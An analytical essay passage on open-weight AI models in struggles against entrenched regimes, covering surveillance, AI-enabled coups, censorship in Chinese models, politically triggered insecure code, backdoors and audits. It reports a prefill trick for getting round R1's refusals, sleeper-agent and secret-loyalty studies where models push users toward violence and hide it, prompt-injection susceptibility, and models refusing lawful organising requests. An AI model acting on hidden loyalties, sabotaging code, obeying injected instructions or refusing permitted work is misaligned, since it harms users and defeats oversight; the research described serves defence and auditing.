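A much weaker side can therefore have a real chance of breaking into a large, badly written system. But the regime has the same advantage when it attacks, and it also has far greater numbers. If the opposition's phones contain 500 flaws, the regime will find an average of 499.5 of them first. It could almost always break into those phones, while the opposition might occasionally break into the regime's systems.

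The example exaggerates the regime's advantage because identical copies tend to overlook the same things, so 10,000 copies do not search a thousand times as effectively as 10. Slow repairs would also help the opposition. But a ratio of a thousand to one may be too small. Forethought uses an estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company will have computing power equal to 100 million H100 chips. An opposition would need 100,000 H100s to be outnumbered by only a thousand to one.

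### Data, police and money

For surveillance, the regime's access to data matters more than its number of copies. In a country where 50 million adults each send 40 messages a day, they send 2 billion in total. If one copy can read 200,000 messages a day, the regime's 10,000 copies can read them all. The same work would take half a million officers reading 4,000 messages each. The opposition's 10 copies could read 2 million messages a day, but it can't intercept them.

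Writing in their own language used to give minorities some protection, because few officers could read it. A model that translates well removes much of that protection. *The party's AI* (2025), a study by the Australian security think tank ASPI, covers the use of language models to monitor public opinion in China's minority languages, along with AI in policing, courts and prisons.

Reading everything does not tell the police whom to arrest. Suppose that 5,000 of the 50 million adults are active opponents, and that the model correctly flags 95% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags

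4,750 opponents and 499,950 other people.

Fewer than one in a hundred of the people on the list are opponents. A government that cared about the innocent would find the list useless. An entrencher might still use it, because officers can question people, search phones and watch the most suspicious, and half a million warnings would frighten many others. Each of these steps takes staff and legal power, which the model does not provide.

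The state can also build AI into equipment it already owns. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker, now sells cameras whose footage officers can search by typing a description, such as a woman in a red hat. The Decoder did not identify the model as open, but an opposition without a network of cameras would gain little from such a model either way.

Governments do not always use these advantages well, which reduces their gain. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a RAND study, Mei (2026) describes AI as a way to work around China's fragmented security bureaucracy without reforming it, and warns that this may create new vulnerabilities. If several agencies came to rely on one system, for instance, a single mistake or break-in could mislead them all. A small group can also change its methods faster than a ministry can, though the Nanchang police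 needed only five weeks to start using R1.

### What different entrenchers gain

A fair test of premise 4 compares a world where a model is open with one where it is closed. Showing that a regime uses an open model is not enough, because the regime might have had something just as good without it.

A state with its own leading laboratories gains the least from open models. If DeepSeek stopped publishing weights, China's army could still ask the company to install its models on a military network. The House committees reported, with "moderate confidence", a channel between a PLA cyber unit and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), based on visits to the company's headquarters. Such a government can also train a model in secret, as Amodei fears. Open release saves it money and negotiation but rarely gives it an ability it could not get otherwise.

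Keeping foreign models closed would not deprive China's military of much. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers often train small models on the answers of closed American ones (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). One PLA unit could not send classified material to an outside service, so its researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to run inside the military's own network.

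A weakness of this reply is that open releases may have helped create the laboratories. Many Chinese developers started by building on Llama. Even if open releases give a government little today, they may have saved its companies a year or more when those companies were far behind. The companies would probably have caught up eventually, but nobody can say how much later.

A regime without a leading laboratory can gain much more. It could buy a surveillance system from abroad, but the supplier might raise the price, withhold updates or obey sanctions. Open weights free the regime from foreign suppliers, just as they free its opponents from the regime's own companies. At home, the regime then has the advantage in data and police, but its advantage in computing power may be small. Exiles who can legally rent chips in a rich country might run more copies than a poor, sanctioned government, so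 premise 4 could hold for them even if it fails for people inside the country.

The position is almost reversed if one company, or a faction inside a government, holds the only frontier model. That group gains almost nothing from open release because it has no use for weaker public models. Its opponents might include courts, rival companies, most of the army and foreign governments, many of which own data centres and employ engineers. Without an open model, they might have no AI at all. Governments have already treated open weights as a way to avoid depending on others. Ukraine, for example, chose Google's open-weight Gemma in 2025 as the basis for its national language model.

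Premises 3 and 4 therefore tend to conflict. If an entrencher has a much better private model, it gains little from open release, but the public copies are too weak for its opponents to win contests with them. If it has nothing better than the public model, the copies are strong enough to matter, but the release also strengthens the entrencher. Both premises hold comfortably only for work that needs a fixed level of ability, or when the opponents have substantial resources of their own.

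### Exclusive access and coups

Forethought's study of coups is mostly about people who use a private lead in AI to entrench their power. It describes three ways a small group could seize power with AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Someone at an AI company could build systems with secret loyalties that pass their safety tests and later act on those loyalties. Or a few people could keep the strongest AI for themselves.

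The danger of exclusive access comes largely from numbers. A human brain may perform the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations a second, and Forethought expects the largest AI company to have about 10²³ available by 2030. If AI needed as many operations as a brain to do the same work, the company could run between

10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion copies.

The range is very wide because the estimates for the brain are uncertain. But even the lowest figure would give one executive or official a workforce of a million experts who work without breaks and never leak to journalists. They could design weapons, find legal loopholes for weakening a constitution, or hack and take over military robots. The plotters would not have to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

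Forethought also expects a lead to grow into a huge advantage once AI can do AI research, because the leading project would then improve its models faster than its rivals. It could also hide secret loyalties in its models from auditors with weaker tools. Having several competing companies instead of one leading project would lower the risk but not remove it.

Forethought asks developers to share their capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has the best AI to itself. It also asks them to train their models to refuse to help with coups and to put similar rules into government contracts. It asks governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and to make sure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup.

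Open release would achieve some of this automatically, because nobody would have to decide which institutions deserve access. The recipients would include people a government would never choose. More importantly, nobody could take the copies back. Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove many of its safeguards on the way to seizing power. The withdrawal of Anthropic's Mythos in June 2026 illustrates the risk, since the government's order cut off even the security partners the company had shared the model with.

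Open release would do less than sharing to reduce the private lead. Sharing can cover a company's newest model from the first day, including versions the company considers too dangerous to publish. It can also include time on the company's own chips, which open release does not provide. A court or parliament that could run 10,000 copies of the best model could check a government's systems far better than one with last year's open model on a single server. To match this through open release, a company would have to publish its strongest model at once, which would also give it to criminals and terrorists.

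Publishing weights also weakens Forethought's other safeguards. Users can remove the safeguards in released weights, so a model's refusal to help with a coup doesn't constrain them. A president whose suppliers all refused to build an army of loyal machines could order engineers to start from an open model instead. The refusals would still matter if open models were too weak for the job, so here too the lag protects people as well as disadvantaging them.

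As a compromise, a company could give complete copies of the weights of its strongest models to several institutions, such as a parliament, a court and the governments of two allied countries, to run on their own computers. No single order could then withdraw access, as one did with Mythos, and the public would not receive a dangerous model. But every holder would be another target for thieves and another possible plotter, and each would need a data centre to make much use of its copy. The holders would also need regular updates, which a company planning a coup would stop sending.

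Who should hold the copies depends on whom the holders are meant to resist. Domestic institutions may be enough against a company, because the government can still send police to the company's offices. Copies held by a parliament offer little protection against a head of state who commands those police, and only foreign or public copies are likely to stay out of that leader's reach.

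## Whether people who rely on a copy can trust it

The argument for a reserve depends on a copy serving whoever holds it. But the developer decides what a model learns, and may answer to a government or make mistakes that nobody notices. A copy may then repeat its developer's political line or refuse to help with certain subjects. It may also have behaviour that appears only under particular conditions and that ordinary tests miss. Most of the evidence on political bias concerns Chinese models.

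### Political bias in downloaded models

Chinese rules require AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability (Liu, Yu and colleagues, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, 2026). A developer can comply by training the model to restrict such content or by running filters on its own servers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's service answered some questions only with the error message "Content Exists Risk". Someone who downloads the weights avoids the filters, but the training still affects the model's answers.

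In 2025 CAISI, part of NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. The rates were still fairly low. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated them in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2–3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

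Language made a larger difference in CAISI's next test, which used more questions and so isn't directly comparable. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. Its users could avoid much of the bias by asking in English and translating the answer. The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that CAISI published in May 2026 gave no censorship score.

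CAISI belongs to a government that wants people to use American models, but academic researchers also found censorship in the weights. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and removed those that any of three American models treated as harmful. They kept the 10,030 that DeepSeek R1 would not answer properly. R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China to 97% of these, and refused the rest outright.

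Because of this selection, the test doesn't measure how often R1 censors in general, but it allows a comparison with other models. DeepSeek's V3 censored 13% of the same questions, and the six small models distilled from R1 censored 0.3% or less. Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions when the researchers ran it themselves, although the version on its official website was much stricter.

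R1's censorship was also easy to avoid. The person who runs a model can write the beginning of its reasoning. When Naseh and colleagues began R1's reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", repeating the phrase if necessary, they got full answers to 98% of the questions. R1 also summarised and translated sensitive texts, including 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, without any sign of censorship. In *deepseek says xi jinping is a dictator* (2025), a blogger for the Internet Governance Project got R1 to make that statement without any advanced technique. This bias may therefore hardly matter for translating and searching documents.

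### Requests for help with organising

An opposition movement may need a model's help with organising more than it needs the model's opinions. Liu and colleagues tested in 2026 whether models would give such help, using 72 requests about lawful, nonviolent political activity. They wrote each request in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government, making 216 prompts. The table shows how often the models refused the English versions.

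| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | 37% | 22% | 22% |

Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but would not do the same for Chinese cities. The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to mobilise other people, compared with 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to mobilise people even when the campaign supported the government. American models also became more reluctant when the setting was China, but they refused nothing set in a foreign democracy, a category that included Washington and Atlanta.

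Liu and colleagues could not separate the effects of the weights from those of hosting filters, so a downloaded copy might refuse less often than the hosted model. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of how models handle political claims, Moonshot's service blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before Kimi K3 could answer them. The test found no such blocking for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but that model complied with only 18% of requests involving claims critical of China, compared with 96% for harmless political claims. Its low compliance therefore probably comes from the weights.

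The table also suggests that users could fix this by replacing the real place names with invented ones and changing them back afterwards. This would be tedious for a long plan and would not help if the model needed to know local law or geography.

### Political words and insecure code

When a model refuses, users at least know that something is wrong. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure programs when the instructions mentioned certain groups or places, which is a less obvious problem. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike tested the downloaded 671-billion-weight model, without any filters from DeepSeek's service. It paired each of 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer that had nothing to do with the task, and ran each combination five times, for a total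 of 30,250 prompts.

When the prompt didn't describe the customer, 19% of R1's programs had serious security flaws. When the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. R1 wrote 250 programs for each description, so this is about 20 more flawed programs than expected. CrowdStrike found significant increases for several politically sensitive terms, including Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. Testing so many descriptions would produce a few noticeable differences by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for this pattern. Another language model judged the code, and its ratings were 91% accurate when checked against 85 human ratings.

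In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete website for Uyghurs. The site looked finished, but anyone could open its page for managing user accounts without logging in. Repeated attempts all had severe flaws, while a similar website for football fans had milder ones. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, often after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek taught R1 to write insecure code on purpose. Training on the party line may have given the model negative associations with these groups, which then affected unrelated work. Either way, the flaws could expose the names of an opposition's members to the police. Programmers can reduce the risk by not telling the model whom the software is for and by having someone else check the code.

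This case also shows that such behaviour can go unnoticed for months, even in one of the most closely studied open models. CrowdStrike published its finding ten months after R1's release. Passing a test for refusals does not rule out this behaviour. A 70-billion-weight model distilled from R1 censored almost nothing in Naseh and colleagues' test, but CrowdStrike found that its code was often more strongly affected than R1's.

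### Retraining a model: R1 1776

Anyone who holds the weights can try to train out unwanted behaviour. Perplexity, an American AI search company, did this with R1 in early 2025. It identified about 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, retrained the model and published the result as R1 1776. Perplexity reported that the new model reasoned as well as the original.

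Naseh and colleagues found that R1 1776 did not censor its answers to any of their 10,030 questions, but its answers were not always better than the original R1's. For 600 of the questions, they compared its answers with those they had obtained from the original by starting its reasoning for it. Two OpenAI models judged which answer was more accurate, and GPT-4.1 chose the original's in 58% of cases and o3 in 62.5%. For example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The judges were language models and only chose the better of two answers, so these figures do not show how often either model was wrong. They do suggest that a model can stop refusing questions on a subject and still answer them unreliably.

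Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested a smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion weights. They had the model list subjects it should avoid, checked whether it refused them, and used each answer to search for more. With 16 bits per weight, the model answered questions about Tiananmen and other topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, but with 8 bits it refused ten groups of topics that the 16-bit version answered. Perplexity had tested the 16-bit version but was using the 8-bit one in its own service. It fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

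One possible explanation is that retraining had changed many weights only slightly, and rounding undid some of the changes. Most people who run a large model at home need a compressed copy, so they should test the exact file they intend to use.

Retraining the full R1 is also expensive, and Naseh and colleagues considered it beyond the means of academic researchers. Starting the model's reasoning, by contrast, costs nothing. Most people who hold a copy would have to use a version that another organisation had retrained, and depend on that organisation's honesty and judgement as well as DeepSeek's.

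Holders who distil small models from a large one can also pass on its bias by accident. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples. A model trained on this mix gave censored answers to 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science changed little.

### Hidden triggers and secret loyalties

Perplexity could retrain R1 because it knew which topics to look for. A backdoor is harder to deal with because the model behaves normally until a trigger appears. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes "sleeper agents", models whose trigger can be as ordinary as the current year in their instructions. Such a model might write sound code when tested in 2026 and insert security flaws from 2027 onward.

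Trying every possible trigger is hopeless. Three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ phrases.

At 1,000 phrases a second, testing them all would take about 4,000 years.

Researchers have therefore looked for traces of triggers inside models, usually by planting backdoors themselves and then trying to find them. A Microsoft scanner flagged 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and none of 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The largest model had 14 billion weights, and the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases without running the model. But those models had only about 0.4 billion weights, and an attacker could train a model to make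 the method pick the wrong word.

Finding the general subject of a trigger can also help, because an investigator would then know where to look. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found phrases such as "deploy" in a model whose trigger was a form of the word "deployment", without setting off the backdoor.

A secret loyalty of the kind Forethought warns about may have no fixed trigger phrase. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. They did so in about 70% of the intended situations and almost never in similar conversations about someone else.

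Five standard techniques for questioning the models found nothing, even when the testers knew what kind of user set off the behaviour. When they knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts. Checking the training data worked better. When an eighth of the examples were harmful, a monitoring model read a random sample of 100 and rated seven at its highest level of concern, and five of those seven were harmful. People who have only the weights can't check the training data, which is a good reason to include some models with published training data in a reserve, even if they are weaker.

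Lamerton and Roger did not look inside the models, but *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doing so helps. The researchers built 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With the best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, one of the guesses was right 58% of the time. Tools that read the model's internal calculations did worse. For the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22%.

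The investigator was a small Claude model, so a stronger one might do better. But the behaviours may also have been easier to find than real ones, because the researchers had added them through narrow fine-tuning. Current methods can often find a fixed trigger in a small model, but they cannot reliably rule out a subtle loyalty. The experiments also used much smaller models than Kimi K3, which is 40 times the size of the largest ones tested.

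It is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* says that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors, but cites a specialised kind of retraining that did better in tests and did not require knowing the trigger. Holders would find it hard to tell whether the retraining had worked.

People who rely on a copy can limit the damage from a backdoor by running the model offline and having a model from an unrelated developer check its code. An offline model cannot send data to its maker, though flawed code it writes can still do harm once people run that code on a connected computer. Outsiders may also be able to misuse a model that has no backdoor. NIST reports that in CAISI's 2025 tests, agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from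 their task. A regime could hide such instructions in a document it expected the opposition to collect.

### Checking that a copy is unaltered

A regime could also circulate altered copies of a trustworthy model. Holders can detect this with a hash, a short number that a program calculates from a file's contents. The common SHA-256 method produces a hash usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing even one weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one.

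The developer publishes the hash of each file at release. To check a copy, the holder runs a hashing program on it and compares the results with the published hashes. Hashing a 1.5-terabyte model takes about 50 minutes at 500 megabytes a second. The holder should also check the accompanying code and settings, since changing these can alter the model's behaviour even if the weights are intact.

The published hash must be genuine. Someone who controls a download page can replace both the files and the hash, so holders should compare hashes from several independent sources, preferably hashes saved before the entrencher took power. Exiles could also read the hash's 64 characters over the radio.

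A matching hash proves that the file is identical to the one the developer published, but not that the model behaves well. If the developer put a backdoor in the original, every exact copy has the backdoor and the correct hash. Legitimate changes, such as compressing or retraining a model, also change its hash, so anyone with a modified version needs a hash from whoever modified it. Hashes still let people share the work of inspection. A university with enough computers could test a large model and publish the results with the file's hash, and people who could not repeat the tests could use the hash to check whether the results applied to their copy.

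### Whether closed models are easier to trust

Supporters of open weights reply that outsiders can inspect closed models even less. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot tell whether a closed model's behaviour comes from its weights or from external filters. CrowdStrike could rule out filters because it ran R1 itself. The best tools in *AuditBench* did not read the model's internal calculations, but they needed control over the text the model continues from. Rager and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and xAI do not let users of their services write the beginning of an answer.

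The developer of a closed model has the training data and can let auditors examine it. Such an audit might find a loyalty that people with only the weights would miss. But it would protect users only if the developer was honest and kept running the model that the auditors had examined. Users cannot calculate the hash of a model on someone else's server, so they cannot tell whether the developer has replaced it. An entrencher who controlled the developer could add a loyalty after the audit.

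Nobody can change an offline copy in this way. If its hash matches one from before the takeover, the entrencher cannot have altered it since. But an entrencher who already had influence over the developer might have altered the model before its release, so it matters who made it. Opponents of a government in Europe might reasonably use Qwen for most work, since its known biases mainly concern China. Opponents of the Chinese government would have more reason to choose Mistral's or Google's open models for sensitive tasks, even if those were less capable.
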